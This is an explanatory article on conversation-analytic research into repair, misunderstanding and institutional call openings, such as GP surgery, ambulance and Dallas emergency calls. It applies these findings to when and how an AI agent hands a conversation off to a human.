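# Designing AI handoff to humans using findings from the study of conversational repair

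## What are conversational repair and handoff?

Conversational repair is how people deal with problems in speaking, hearing or understanding while they talk. For example, a listener misses a word and asks "Sorry?", or a speaker says "Saturday", stops, and says "Friday" instead, and the conversation carries on. Handoff, a term from the design of automated services, means passing an interaction or task from an AI agent to a person. An agent is an AI system that converses or acts on someone's behalf. A bank's chat assistant hands off when it puts a customer through to a member of staff, and a software agent does so when it stops halfway through a job and leaves the rest to an engineer.

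Sociologists have studied conversational repair since the 1960s. Their findings are relevant to deciding when a chatbot should hand a conversation to a human, because a handoff often happens after one party has not understood the other and attempts to fix the problem have failed.

### Conversation analysis and its evidence

Most of the detailed findings about repair come from conversation analysis, the study of how people organize talk turn by turn. Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed it within American sociology in the 1960s and 1970s. Its practitioners record conversations that would have happened anyway, among friends at home or in clinics, classrooms and offices. They rely on recordings because, as Hoey and Kendrick (2018) explain in *Conversation Analysis*, memories and field notes of a conversation are always incomplete, and people's intuitions about how they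 talk often conflict with how they actually talk.

The analyst transcribes the recording, marking silences in tenths of a second, overlapping speech, laughter, in-breaths and stretched sounds, because nobody can know in advance which of these the speakers relied on. When the analyst notices something interesting, they collect every similar case from more recordings, including near misses, and revise their description until it fits them. Doctoral theses in the field have used 10 to 50 hours of recordings.

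Conversation analysts study what each turn does. Raymond, Clift and colleagues, in *Methods in Conversation Analysis*, give the example of a nod, which may grant a request for more food at a dinner table or buy a Ming vase at an auction. To decide what a turn did, analysts look at how the next speaker responded, a method they call the next-turn proof procedure. Dingemanse and Enfield (2015), in *Other-initiated repair across languages*, apply it to the word "Really?". In one of their Dutch recordings, a listener says it on hearing that most people never realized a certain woman came from abroad. The speaker agrees that it is inconceivable, without repeating or explaining anything. She therefore took "Really?" as surprise, and the case is left out of their collection of repairs. They add that "proof" is too strong a word, because the response can rule out a reading but cannot conclusively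 establish one. Since a word like "Really?" doesn't always signal trouble, searching chat logs for certain words may be an unreliable way to find it.

### A repair, turn by turn

In an invented call to a dental surgery, the caller asks, "Can I move my check-up to Friday?" The receptionist says, "This Friday?" The caller answers, "No, Friday the twentieth," and the receptionist says, "Let me see what we have."

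The trouble source, the stretch of talk that speakers treat as the problem, is the word "Friday" in the caller's request. "This Friday?" is the repair initiation, which signals that there is a problem. "No, Friday the twentieth" is the solution. The receptionist then returns to the unanswered request with "Let me see what we have."

Dingemanse and Enfield call the initiation and solution together a side sequence, a brief departure from the main business of the talk. In one of their cases, from a Siwu-speaking family in Ghana, a mother asks her son to bring her "the thingy". He says "what?", she asks again and this time names the small pot, and he fetches it. She could have just repeated herself, but she evidently allowed that he might have heard her clearly and still not known which thing she meant.

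If the receptionist had booked the coming Friday without asking, the result would have been a silent misunderstanding, one that neither party has noticed or signalled. The caller might still have caught it when the receptionist read the date back, and said, "No, I meant the twentieth." Analysts call this kind of late correction third-position repair.

Nobody in the dental call made a mistake. "Friday" was the right word, but it fit two dates. Because of cases like this, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks chose the word "repair" over "correction" in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, the 1977 paper that set out the system. Their tapes of American conversation include speakers searching for a forgotten name, and one who replaces "the bell" with "the doorbell" for no apparent reason. They also include plain errors that pass without comment, such as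 a saleswoman's "which is the newest fragrances". They concluded that no stretch of talk is in principle immune from repair. Trouble is whatever the parties treat as trouble, so counting the errors in a transcript does not measure it.

### Who starts a repair and who finishes it

The person who signals a problem may not be the person who solves it. Schegloff and colleagues therefore classified repairs by who initiates them and who completes them. In each case, that person is either "self", the speaker of the trouble source, or "other", anyone else. All four combinations occur in their recordings.

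| Initiated by | Completed by | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Self | Self | A speaker says "this year", then "I mean this quarter" |
| Other | Self | Dan says that Al is here today; Roger asks "He is?"; Dan amends it to "Well he was" |
| Self | Other | A speaker cannot think of Mr Watts's first name; the listener supplies "Dan" |
| Other | Other | A speaker says a group was "playing around"; the listener offers "fooling around" |

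The dental call belongs in the second row, since the receptionist raised the problem and the caller solved it. Repairs can also fail, whoever starts them. In one case, Roger remarks that something is kind of weird, gets a small laugh and two seconds of silence, and asks the others what they think. After two more seconds, Ken says "Hm?" and Roger says "Forget it." However, Schegloff and colleagues report that repair is quick and successful in the great majority of cases.

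The four combinations differ widely in frequency. Speakers correct themselves much more often than others correct them, and the 1977 paper mainly explains why. In the paper, "preference" for self-correction refers to how conversation distributes the chances to make a repair, not to a speaker's wish.

Speakers get the first chance to repair trouble in their own talk, within the turn that contains it, and another in the short beat after that turn ends. Most repairs start and finish in one of these places. Listeners seldom interrupt to point out trouble, and they often wait a moment longer than they need to after the turn ends, which gives the speaker time to fix it unprompted. When listeners do step in, they mostly point to the trouble and leave the speaker to fix it, even when they could do so themselves. For example, when Ken says he likes the waiter over there, Al plainly knows the right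 word but only asks "Wait-er?" Ken says "Waitress, sorry," and Al replies "That's better."

Schegloff and colleagues also argue that a listener who has understood a turn well enough to correct it has understood it well enough to answer it, and the speaker is waiting for an answer. A correction in its place tends to come across as disagreement, so listeners who do correct often phrase the correction as a guess. When a woman calls single beds "awfully thin", for example, a friend asks whether she means narrow. Schegloff and colleagues note one apparent exception, based on limited material. Parents correct their children fairly freely, and the same may hold for anyone still learning to do something.

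The finding that self-repair is more common than repair by others looks safe. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) supported it with examples and an argument, but no counts. Moerman (1977), in *The preference for self-correction in a Tai conversational corpus*, reported a similar preference in Thai. Healey, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *Negotiating shared understanding*, review later work on large collections of transcripts, which found a spoken repair in roughly one turn out of three, or once every 36 words. They confirm that self-repair is the more common kind.

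### Three ways to signal a problem

When the listener raises the problem, they nearly always do so in one of three ways. In an open request for repair, such as "Huh?" or "Sorry?", the listener does not specify the problem. In a request for a specific item, such as "Who?" or "Which Friday?", the listener identifies the part that needs attention. In an understanding check, such as "This Friday?", the listener guesses what was meant and asks for confirmation.

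The receptionist's choice of question determines how much work each person does. If the receptionist says "Sorry?", the caller has to make the whole request again without knowing whether the line was bad or the request was odd. If the receptionist says "Which Friday?", the caller only has to give a date and can tell that the rest got through. If the receptionist says "This Friday?", the caller may only need to say "yes". The receptionist has then done most of the work and has stated a specific interpretation, so the caller can tell if it is wrong.

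Face to face, people can signal a problem without words. Healey and colleagues describe two students planning an imaginary flat. One says she wants things that don't fall apart, the other looks puzzled, and she adds "like the bench?" He keeps looking puzzled until she makes clear that she means the bench in their current flat. On the telephone or in a text chat, she could not see that look.

The best evidence on the three forms comes from *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015). The researchers filmed families and friends talking in 12 languages from 8 language families on 5 continents, including Mandarin, Icelandic, Lao and Argentine Sign Language. They took ten-minute segments from as many different conversations as they could and collected every listener-initiated repair. Their procedure, published separately in *A coding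 scheme for other-initiated repair across languages* (Dingemanse, Kendrick and Enfield, 2016), required coders to defend each decision with evidence from the conversation itself and otherwise to enter "can't tell".

The 48.5 hours of conversation contained 2,053 cases, or one about every 1.4 minutes, and 95% came within about four minutes of the previous one. The count excludes problems that speakers corrected unprompted, so repair as a whole is more frequent. The three forms accounted for 92% of cases on average across the languages.

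The lengths of the turns reflected this division of work. Open requests averaged 3.7 written characters, requests for a specific item 10.4, and understanding checks 13.0. The solutions that followed got shorter in the same order, relative to the original turn. Signal and solution together were on average about as long as the turn they repaired. Repairs matched with randomly chosen turns were 1.7 times as long as those turns.

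The main finding is that people tend to make the most specific request for repair they can. The estimated chance that a listener would use an open request, such as "Huh?", was 39% in undemanding conditions, 78% when there was noise during the troublesome turn, and 76% when the listener was busy with something else. People fall back on open requests when they have little chance of catching more of what was said. After an open request failed to settle the matter, the chance of another was only about 17%.

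Schegloff and colleagues had already described this climb in English. In one of their cases a man says that his cousin teaches "there". His listener asks "Where", then "Columbia?", then "You mean Manhattan?", and each attempt commits the listener to more than the last. (The guess is wrong, and it clears the matter up anyway.)

Dingemanse and colleagues see a kind of altruism in the pattern, because listeners could minimize their own effort by saying "Huh?" every time and leaving the other person to resolve the problem. That interpretation is plausible, though they recorded the circumstances of each repair and could not measure how much the listener had understood. The evidence for consistency across unrelated languages is stronger, and *Interactive repair and the foundations of language* (Dingemanse and Enfield, 2024) counts repair among the universals of language use.

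The rate of one repair every 1.4 minutes comes from relaxed talk among people who knew each other well, often while they ate, cooked or played games. The sample contains no service calls. Healey and colleagues cite evidence that the frequency and mix of repairs differ between everyday conversation and talk organized around a task, so a company can't assume that the rate is a suitable benchmark for its helpline.

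### The three parts of a handoff

Suppose now that an AI agent answers the dental surgery's telephone. It offers the coming Friday, the caller says "No, the twentieth", and it offers the coming Friday again. A good handoff from this point has three parts. First, the agent has to notice the failure, in this case that it repeated its offer after the caller corrected the date. Second, it has to decide to yield, judging that a person is more likely to settle the matter than another attempt, and that the gain is worth the caller's wait and the receptionist's time. Third, it has to transfer the call, which involves finding someone who is free, telling the caller about the transfer, and passing on the requested date and what has gone wrong.

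Detecting trouble, deciding when to hand off, and passing on what the caller has already said are separate abilities, and an agent can have any of them without the others. One agent detects the trouble and apologizes, then tries the same thing a fourth time. Another hands off at the first "Sorry?" and sends staff many calls it could have handled. A third gets both judgements right but puts the caller in a queue, and the receptionist who eventually answers asks, "How can I help?" The remedies also differ. Better detection, for example, doesn't help a caller who has to start again from the beginning.

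Research on repair can inform how an AI notices trouble and decides whether to hand off. People usually signal trouble openly, in the next turn, and in a form that gives some indication of how much they have understood. A customer who moves from "Sorry?" to "You mean the delivery charge?" is making progress, while one who keeps correcting the same word is not. Repair between people also has an order of who tries next: the speaker of the trouble source has the first chance, the listener helps by locating the problem, and occasionally somebody says "Forget it." Repairs are so common among friends, and succeed so reliably, that a single repair is a poor reason to hand off. These design inferences come from human talk and assume that people signal trouble to a machine roughly as they do to each other. Repair research offers much less on the transfer itself, because in nearly all of its recordings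 the people who had the trouble also resolved it. Calls to institutions provide closer evidence, since a caller has to establish with a stranger, in the first few seconds, who has answered and what the call is about.

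## How do people notice a misunderstanding, and when do they stop trying to fix it?

People usually notice a misunderstanding in the reply. Somebody who answers "How are you?" with "Fine" shows that they heard a question, thought the speaker had finished, and took the question as a routine enquiry rather than a cue for a long story. Schegloff (1992) uses this exchange in *Repair after Next Turn* to make the general point that almost any turn shows how its speaker understood an earlier one, usually the one just before. The earlier speaker can compare that understanding with what they meant. If the two match, the conversation continues without anyone having to check explicitly.

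An AI agent's reply may or may not let the other person notice a misunderstanding. Suppose a caller to a dental surgery wants Friday the twentieth and the agent has settled on the thirteenth. The caller can catch the error if the agent says "I've moved your check-up to Friday the thirteenth", but not if it says "That's all done for you". This is a fairly safe inference from human talk. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, gives an invented case with higher stakes. A head of state asks an AI assistant to write to a defence ministry, without saying whether the ministry should prepare for an action or carry it out. The assistant picks the more drastic reading, and nothing in the exchange shows that another was possible.

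### Third-position repair, step by step

In one of Schegloff's recordings, from a civil defence headquarters, Annie, the press officer, asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. "Most of 'em," he says, and starts pointing: "This, this, this." Annie tells him she means the roads, not the shelters. He says "Oh!", thinks for eight seconds, and begins to name closed roads.

Annie's question is in first position and the engineer's answer is in second. Her correction comes in third position because she could see the misunderstanding only after he answered. He had no reason to ask for clarification, since the question made sense to him.

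These corrections have up to four parts, nearly always in the same order:

1. A short warning, usually "No", that a correction is coming.
2. An acceptance of the reply, such as "That's okay". Speakers use this almost only when the listener has heard a complaint and apologized or made an excuse.
3. A rejection of the listener's reading: "I don't mean on the shelters".
4. A new version of the original turn: "I mean on the roads".

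Speakers often leave out parts of a repair. Annie used only the last two. Bonnie, who is trying to organize a New Year's Eve party, tells her boyfriend that it bugs her when people only say "maybe". He has just said "maybe" himself, and he apologizes. She replies, "No, that's okay, I mean y'know I can understand", which contains a warning, an acceptance and a new version. Schegloff argues that speakers work to keep the parts in order. Some start the new version too early, break off, put in the part they skipped, and then begin the new version again.

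The correction gives the listener another chance to answer, and the second answer is normally different from the first. An agent that hears "No, I mean the roads" should therefore answer the original question about the roads, not just apologize.

Third-position repair requires speakers to work out from a reply how they were misunderstood. To say "No, I mean the roads", Annie had to understand the engineer's answer well enough to see which question he thought he was answering. According to Schegloff, speakers manage this surprisingly often, but when a reply seems baffling, they can only ask what it meant.

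### Why later chances are scarce

Sacks and Schegloff, in a manuscript from about 1971, observed that repair starts most often in the turn that contains the trouble, less often in the next turn, and less often still in the one after that. People fix some of the problems at each point, so fewer are left for the next.

The listener has the next regular opportunity to fix a misunderstanding. Marty, a visiting researcher, asks the keeper of supplies whether she has a calendar. She says yes and reaches for the one on her desk. He asks if she has one that hangs on the wall. "Oh, you want one," she says. She had thought he wanted to look up a date, but his second question showed her that he wanted a calendar to keep. Schegloff calls this fourth-position repair. He found only a handful of cases and asks readers to treat his account with special caution. Healey and colleagues describe a coding scheme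 that omits it because it is too rare to be worth counting.

After that, conversation has no regular place for catching a misunderstanding. In every case described so far, people caught it because someone built on an earlier turn and so showed how they had understood it. Once the subject changes, this may never happen. The number of turns that have passed matters less than whether someone returns to the earlier remark. On a radio phone-in about juvenile crime, a teenage caller said that suburban kids mostly don't "rob" for the sake of the goods. More than a page of transcript later, the host picked the word up again by mentioning a kid who robs a store. This gave the caller the chance to correct him, and he immediately explained that he had meant broken school windows, not major crimes.

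A vague signal such as "Huh?" normally points to what the other person has just said. Dingemanse and colleagues estimated that the chance of such an open request fell from 39% to 16% when other talk had come between the trouble and the signal. A listener who wants to return to something earlier has to say what it was. People occasionally deal with trouble after all the usual positions for repair have passed. Ekberg analyses one example, which he presents as rare, in *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space*.

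In Schegloff's most striking case, two speakers missed every chance to fix a misunderstanding in their first call. During the Vietnam War, a caller and a radio host were discussing American withdrawal, and the host brought up the Korean War as a comparison. Both men then said "there" without naming a country. When the caller said that American troops were there under the United Nations, he meant Korea, but the host thought he meant Vietnam and asked where he had got "that cockeyed idea". By the end of the call they were nearly shouting, and the host had told the caller to check his facts. The caller did, and rang back with a page number from the 1968 World Almanac. The host realized only then that they had been talking about different countries, and he apologized. Neither had asked "Where?" in the first call, because each thought he understood the other perfectly and that the other was wrong.

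The second call happened only because the programme took calls and the host had invited the caller to ring again. A customer who has argued with a company's agent may not get a chance to call back, or may not want one. One precaution is to raise the doubtful point again before the conversation ends, for example by reading the date back.

### When the first repair fails

The shortest repairs succeed at once. In Kendrick (2015), in *Other-initiated repair in English*, Jessica asks Josh if he was drunk last night, he says "What?", she asks again, and he says "Yeah". Kendrick collected 227 repairs started by listeners, from 411 minutes of video of British and American friends and families. (Much of this material also forms the English part of the 12-language study, so the two are not independent.)

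Kendrick describes three ways in which a repair grows longer. The solution may contain a new problem, another listener may still be lost after the first has understood, or the solution may not work. All three occur in one conversation among housemates. James asks when the others will be ready. "Ready for what?" asks Kerry. "To do the boost," he says, which prompts "What boost?" He answers "Out the room", which is enough for Kerry but not for Ben, who asks "What room?", then "What's a boost?", and finally says "I don't understand". James says "Leave", and Ben can then answer him. James seems to have been obscure on purpose. Still, "I don't understand" appears only this once in the collection, after other attempts at repair had failed. People evidently don't say it lightly, so an agent that waits for those words before handing off to a human will act too late.

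The later attempts in that conversation keep naming particular words, which fits the general pattern. Dingemanse and colleagues found that listeners who had already used a specific form went back to an open request like "Huh?" only about 20% of the time on the next attempt. The figure was similar for listeners who had begun with "Huh?", so people seldom use an open request on a second attempt, whatever the first one was. They may also change form without waiting for an answer. One speaker in Kendrick's collection asks "Who?", hears no reply for 0.4 seconds, and then guesses "in France?"

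Repeating the words will probably help if the listener missed them, but it may not if something else went wrong. It failed in another of Schegloff's radio calls, in which both men changed their approach.

The caller has lost his driving licence and wants advice. He mentions that he works in a driving school, and the host assumes that he is an instructor. Puzzled about how an instructor can work without a licence, the host asks what he does at the school. The caller says, "Excuse me?" The host repeats the question in the same words, which doesn't help. The caller had probably heard it the first time but couldn't see why the host would ask it. He then picks out the phrase that bothers him and asks what the host means by it. This time the host states what he has been assuming: "Well you work at a driving school, right?" The caller says yes, but he only runs errands to the motor vehicle office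 and isn't an instructor yet. The host replies, "Oh I see."

A second "Excuse me?" or "What do you mean?" after a faithful repetition suggests that the words were not the problem. The next step is to say what prompted the question. People also reword without being asked to. When the director at the civil defence headquarters asked about the weather, he got estimated gusts and sustained wind speeds, so he asked again and offered ordinary words to choose from: was it raining, or windy, or what? In Schegloff's collection, speakers who correct a misunderstanding seldom repeat themselves more clearly, and far more often rephrase, draw a contrast, give specific options or explain. Schegloff's later article *On dispensability* shows that even when people repeat themselves, they sometimes drop words they no longer need or add ones they had left out.

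People may also need to hear a wrong answer before they can tell what kind of repair the situation needs. A fire dispatcher asks a caller for the house number, and the caller says, "No phone." The dispatcher says, "Sir?" and the caller replies more firmly, "No phone at all." The dispatcher now sees what the caller heard, says "No I mean the house number", and gets it. The open request, "Sir?", did not get the house number, but it exposed the misunderstanding.

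Dingemanse and colleagues coded whether each signal was a first or a later attempt, but their article reports only how the form changed, not how often one attempt was enough. Schegloff and colleagues stated that most repairs succeed quickly but gave no percentage. A designer who wants a rule such as "hand off after two failed attempts" can't take the number from this research, but can use its distinction between a second attempt that narrows the problem down and one that repeats the first.

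### Why people leave trouble alone

Repair delays the rest of the conversation. When a receptionist asks "Which Friday?", the caller's request has to wait until the caller answers. Conversation analysts use the word progressivity for the tendency of talk to keep moving toward whatever is due next.

Stivers and Robinson (2006), in *A preference for progressivity in interaction*, studied about 260 questions put to one person in a group, taken from videos of American families, friends and medical visits. The person asked gave an answer in roughly 85% of cases. In one of the other cases, a mother at a family dinner asks, "What're you doing Dad?" He is bent over the telephone and doesn't respond. After seven tenths of a second their son says, "He's listening." The person addressed ordinarily has the right to answer, but when that person is slow or has difficulty, others step in and nobody treats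 it as rude. Stivers and Robinson conclude that getting an answer takes priority over getting it from the person who was asked.

They also found that people go to some trouble to answer a question even when they could say "I don't know". One man, asked whether the French fries are done, crosses the kitchen to look at them. A woman, asked how Aunt Kallie is, says, "Well, I suspect she's better", and it gradually emerges that she has no recent news. So an agent that asks customers a question is likely to get answers, including from customers who are guessing.

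Stivers and Robinson class a request for repair as a response that holds up the sequence. People therefore plausibly avoid repair when they can get by without it, though the figures in their study measure who answers questions, not how often someone holds back a "Sorry?". Alan Firth (1996) studied that behaviour more directly in business telephone calls between people speaking English as a foreign language. He described listeners "letting it pass", meaning that they say nothing about an unclear word because they expect it to become clear or stop mattering.

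Speakers who know that the other person has misunderstood them sometimes let it pass too. In one of Schegloff's recordings, two sisters are talking on the telephone, and Betty asks whether Ann's husband, Bud, didn't go golfing then. Ann thinks the question is about her and complains that she can't go in a boat for a long time. Betty says "Awww", waits for the complaint to finish, and asks "Bud wasn't playing golf?" as though it had just occurred to her. The misunderstanding is plain in the transcript, but Betty never repairs it, so anyone searching for a repair phrase such as "No, I mean" would miss it.

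The absence of repair therefore does not prove understanding. Schegloff says that when no one has repaired a turn at any of the repair positions, the parties can usually treat the understanding as settled. But he adds that this isn't a guarantee, because some speakers never return to the point. A chat log with no corrections may record a customer who understood everything, one who decided a correction wasn't worth the effort, or one who hadn't noticed a misunderstanding.

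### Calls to doctors' surgeries

A call can also fail when both people understand each other. A patient rings a surgery and asks for an appointment on Friday afternoon. The receptionist says that Friday is full, and a silence of more than a second and a half follows. She repeats that it is full and starts to say goodbye. The patient asks if it's worth trying the sister surgery. That is full too, and the call ends with no appointment and no suggestion of another day.

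This call comes from research on three English GP surgeries by Rein Sikveland, Elizabeth Stokoe and Jon Symonds. In *Patient burden during appointment-making telephone calls to GP practices* (2016), they name the problem "patient burden" and define it by the trouble that patients display in pursuing a service. It arises at two points in a call. Early on, a receptionist who can't meet the first request may offer nothing else, which leaves the patient to think of alternatives. At the end, a receptionist may begin to close the call without confirming the appointment or saying what happens next, and the patient has to reopen it. In one example, a patient waiting for an X-ray result has to ask when to ring back. In more than half of the appointment calls, receptionists confirmed the details only after the patient had pushed for them.

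The team recorded 2,780 incoming calls in October 2014 and took the first 150 from each surgery. After removing three calls from other professionals, they had 447. They studied the calls turn by turn before writing the coding questions, so the categories came from the recordings. Two people then coded a fifth of the calls separately. Their agreement was 0.78, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For an outside measure, the team used a national survey in which patients rate their surgery.

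| Surgery | Calls with patient burden | Patients rating appointment-making as good | Patients finding receptionists helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest burden | 15 of 150 (10%) | 88% | 97% |
| Middle | 28 of 149 (19%) | 82% | 91% |
| Highest burden | 46 of 148 (31%) | 59% | 82% |

The surgeries clearly differed in burden, and the more burden a surgery had, the lower its patient satisfaction. But with only three surgeries, the rankings would line up this way by chance one time in six. The people who filled in the survey were not necessarily the ones recorded, and a shortage of appointments might both increase burden and make patients less satisfied, whatever the receptionists said. The study therefore provides solid evidence of how the calls went, but only suggestive evidence of a link between burden and satisfaction.

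When an agent can't do what the caller asked, it should offer the best alternative without waiting for the caller to suggest one, and it should confirm what was agreed before saying goodbye. A caller's politeness is a poor guide to whether the agent has succeeded. Patients thanked the receptionist in almost every call, even when they got nothing, although their thanks were warmer when the call had gone well.

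### Signs of failure, from explicit to faint

The table orders the signs by how much interpretation they need, starting with those a listener can take at face value. This order is a judgement, since none of these studies ranks the signs. Only repeated requests and pushing for service are backed by sizeable counts. Those counts describe how people behave once trouble has arisen, but they don't show how likely a conversation with a given sign is to end badly.

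| Sign | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Saying outright that one is lost | "I don't understand" | A single case among Kendrick's 227 |
| Correcting the reply | "No I mean the house number" | Schegloff's collected examples, with no rate |
| Revising one's own reading | "Oh, you want one" | A handful of cases in Schegloff |
| Asking for repair again | "What room?", then "What's a boost?" | Counts of the forms people use, in 12 languages, by Dingemanse and colleagues |
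| Pushing for something the other side should have offered | Asking when to ring back | Counts from 447 surgery calls |
| Arguing over a fact that each side thinks is obvious | Korea and Vietnam | A single case in Schegloff |
| Asking the same thing later as if it were new | "Bud wasn't playing golf?" | A single case in Schegloff |
| Hesitating or hedging before an answer | "Well, I suspect she's better" | Examples in Stivers and Robinson, with no rate |
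| Giving shorter thanks at the end | "Thanks" where others say "Thank you very much" | Examples from the surgery calls |

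## What does the opening of a call to an institution settle, and how does it go wrong?

By the end of the opening, both people know who has answered, which institution that person speaks for, and what the caller wants. This usually takes a few seconds. In one recorded call, a receptionist names a veterinary practice and its branch, adds "Maggie speaking" and asks how she can help. The caller says hello, then "um", and asks for an appointment to get the cat vaccinated. In *The conversational action test*, Albert, Housley and colleagues (2025) used calls like this one as a standard for judging an AI system that made telephone bookings.

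### From the ring to the reason for the call

Schegloff described the structure of telephone openings in papers from 1968 and 1986, and Whalen and Zimmerman (1987) studied citizens' calls to the emergency services in *Sequential and institutional contexts in calls for help*. The ringing phone is a summons, and when somebody picks up and speaks, the caller learns that a person is there and can hear.

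In a private call, the two people then have to work out who they are talking to, often from the voice alone. In a call to an institution, the person answering gives the institution's name instead. The cat's owner doesn't need to recognize Maggie, but does need to know that this is the vet's and that whoever answered can make appointments. Once the receptionist names the practice, both know that one is there to provide a service and the other to ask for it.

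After any greetings, the caller reaches what Schegloff called the anchor position, the slot for the first topic. Friends can put anything there, or get to it early. *Hijacking the dispatch protocol* (Riou, Ball and colleagues, 2018) reprints one of Schegloff's calls, in which Yvonne gives her name and then apologizes for Sunday, skipping the how-are-yous. In a call to an institution, the slot is for the reason for the call, and the answerer will take whatever the caller says there as the reason. So a woman who tells an ambulance service that her boyfriend is foaming at the mouth has asked for an ambulance, although she hasn't mentioned one.

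Sometimes the first attempt at an opening fails. In a call from Schegloff's 1968 paper, a dispatcher says "Police Desk" twice, gets no reply, and tries "Hello, police desk" and then "Hello". The caller finally says "Hello", and the dispatcher starts again with "Hello. Police Desk?" Conversation analysts call the caller's "Hello" a second summons. It does the same job as the ringing phone and cancels what the answerer has said so far, so that both people can start again. Callers use it when they have heard nothing or when both people have talked at once. According to research that Albert and colleagues cite, Korean callers also use it to hear a voice again when they haven't recognized it.

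### Scripts that ask for something else first

Ambulance services often script the call-taker's first words because they need certain facts quickly. In Perth, Western Australia, call-takers opened by asking for the address of the emergency, and asked what had happened only after they had the address and a telephone number. This order lets an ambulance leave as soon as the urgency is clear, but callers expect to begin by saying why they are ringing.

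Riou and colleagues analysed 200 Perth calls from 2014 and 2015 about patients whom paramedics found in cardiac arrest. In 66 of them, the caller said, or began to say, what was wrong before the call-taker had asked. Call-takers cut off 10 of these callers before they could finish. In 19 of the 66 calls, the call-taker gave no sign of having registered the information. One woman said she thought her husband had just died, and the call-taker replied, "What's the address?" The call-taker had typed "? husband dead" into the record, but the caller couldn't see that.

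Early information can also get lost. While the call-taker was reading back another caller's address, the caller added that her mother couldn't breathe. When the call-taker asked what had happened, the daughter didn't repeat this. She described a collapse and funny noises, a voice in the background mentioned a seizure, and the call-taker recorded "collapsed/ seizure". By the time the call-taker reached the scripted question about breathing, "she can't breathe" had weakened to "she's finding it hard to breathe". When pressed on whether her mother was breathing, the daughter said "yeah".

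Some call-takers handled an early explanation by repeating it back to the caller. An elderly woman opened with "I don't know whether it's an emergency" and went on to say that she couldn't wake her husband. The call-taker said "okay" and "yes", took her address and number, and then said, "So you can't wake up your husband." She only had to confirm it. The scripted line, "tell me exactly what happened", tends to work less well after an early explanation because callers hear it as a request for something new. Riou and colleagues call the repeat "apparently effective", which is a fair description because the evidence comes from comparing individual calls, not from a trial.

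Ambulance call-takers in England begin by asking whether the patient is breathing and awake, to pick out the most urgent cases before the longer set of questions. *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2024) examined how this worked in one service in the South West. The researchers sampled 50 calls, 30 at random and 20 for variety, from 1,344 made in 2018 and 2019 about patients who were alive when the call began and went into cardiac arrest before reaching hospital. In half of the sampled calls, the service had first put the patient in its top priority category. The researchers then dropped 12 calls, for example because the patient had probably arrested already, and transcribed the openings of the other 38.

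In half of the openings, the caller gave the reason for the call while the call-taker was still asking the first few questions. The share was similar in both priority groups (53% and 47%). Kirby and colleagues describe a clash of agendas in which the caller wants to report what has happened and get an ambulance, while the call-taker wants a yes or a no.

Some callers were not in a position to answer. One, asked if the patient was breathing, said "no" and described blood and a collapse. Asked again, the caller said "yeah". The third time, it emerged that the caller was outside the pub and the patient was inside. The script was written for callers who are with the patient. Another caller, asked whether a woman was breathing normally, said "yes well" and began to explain that she had been ill in bed all week and had just fallen off the toilet. The call-taker accepted the "yes" and asked if she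 was awake. The script doesn't require call-takers to ask about breathing again after that, so a hesitant "yes" can be treated as a definite one.

The transcripts are good evidence that the script conflicts with callers' expectations. They can't show that another opening would do better, because every call used the same script and every patient went on to arrest. The script also has some merit, since Kirby and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the opening questions identified, within 30 seconds, 75% of the patients who needed an immediate response. They suggest a modest change, with a quick greeting and a very brief warning that questions are coming and that quick, accurate answers matter.

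*Psychologists helped these ambulance phone operators to answer their calls more efficiently* (Fradera, 2016) describes a test of a changed opening in South Africa. Claire Penn and colleagues found that call-takers in the Western Cape were losing time by answering as "Emergency Medical Services", which they often had to explain meant the ambulance. Callers also wanted to know whom they were speaking to, and some calls drifted into "How are you?" and "Fine, and yourself?" The team changed the opening to "Ambulance service, Simon speaking". Over one 12-hour shift of 1,100 calls, the average call was four seconds shorter than on the previous shift. The two shifts may have differed in other ways, but this is still more direct evidence than the transcripts can give that the wording of a first turn affects the length of a call.

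### The Dallas call

Callers also listen to the questions for signs of what will happen next. Kent and Antaki (2020) ranked the first questions that British police call-takers ask from least to most sceptical. A question about the caller's location suggests that the police will act, and an open request for more information is neutral. If the call-taker questions whether the matter is relevant, or rephrases the caller's reason for calling, the police will probably refuse to act.

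In January 1984, Larry Boff called for an ambulance because his stepmother, Lillian, who was 60, was having difficulty breathing. He reached a nurse whom the Dallas Fire Department employed to screen calls, and he heard nearly every question as a refusal. NZPA-Reuter's *Nurse argued, and woman died*, a news report from that March, follows the department's transcript of the call.

BusinessGhana's *The simple words that save lives*, a reprint of a later BBC article, quotes some of the questions. The nurse asked whether this was a house or an apartment. "It is a home," Boff said. When she asked to speak to his stepmother, he said his stepmother seemed incoherent. The nurse asked why. "How the hell do I know?" he replied. When she objected to the swearing, he complained that her questions were stupid.

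Boff asked the nurse why she wasn't sending an ambulance. She told him that ambulances came out only for life-threatening emergencies, and he said that this was one. The nurse then passed him to her supervisor, a fire captain, who insisted that he answer her questions. Boff demanded to hear the questions "before she dies", and swore again. The captain said he would hang up if Boff swore once more. The demand to speak to Mrs Boff continued, and Boff put the phone down.

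Six minutes later his roommate rang and met the same resistance from the same nurse. She sent an ambulance only when he told her that the two men thought Mrs Boff was dead. It arrived twelve minutes after the first call had begun, and the paramedics pronounced her dead. A department official later acknowledged that the nurse and the captain had handled the call incorrectly. (The two accounts differ on some points, including whether the nurse lost her job. The 1984 report, which has her back at work and then moved to clerical duties, is closer to the events.)

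Whalen, Zimmerman and Whalen (1988) devoted *When words fail* to this call. They concluded that the effect of words depends on where they come in a sequence of talk and how the other person treats them. Boff had already given the address and described the breathing trouble. A doctor with another city's fire department thought this was enough to justify sending an ambulance, a fire engine and paramedics. But Boff and the nurse understood the call differently. Boff had ordered an ambulance and was waiting for it, while the nurse was working out whether he should have one.

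After that, every routine question made things worse. A caller who takes a question for an obstacle answers it curtly or not at all, so the call-taker has to ask again, which confirms the caller's suspicion. Tanya Stivers, a sociologist quoted by BusinessGhana, says that Boff didn't hear the questions as an attempt to help, and that callers often mistake such questions for gatekeeping. The crew needed the answer to the question about the house to know which stretcher to bring, but Boff had no way of knowing that. He was also partly right about the gatekeeping, since the nurse's job was to screen calls and she had told him that only some emergencies qualified.

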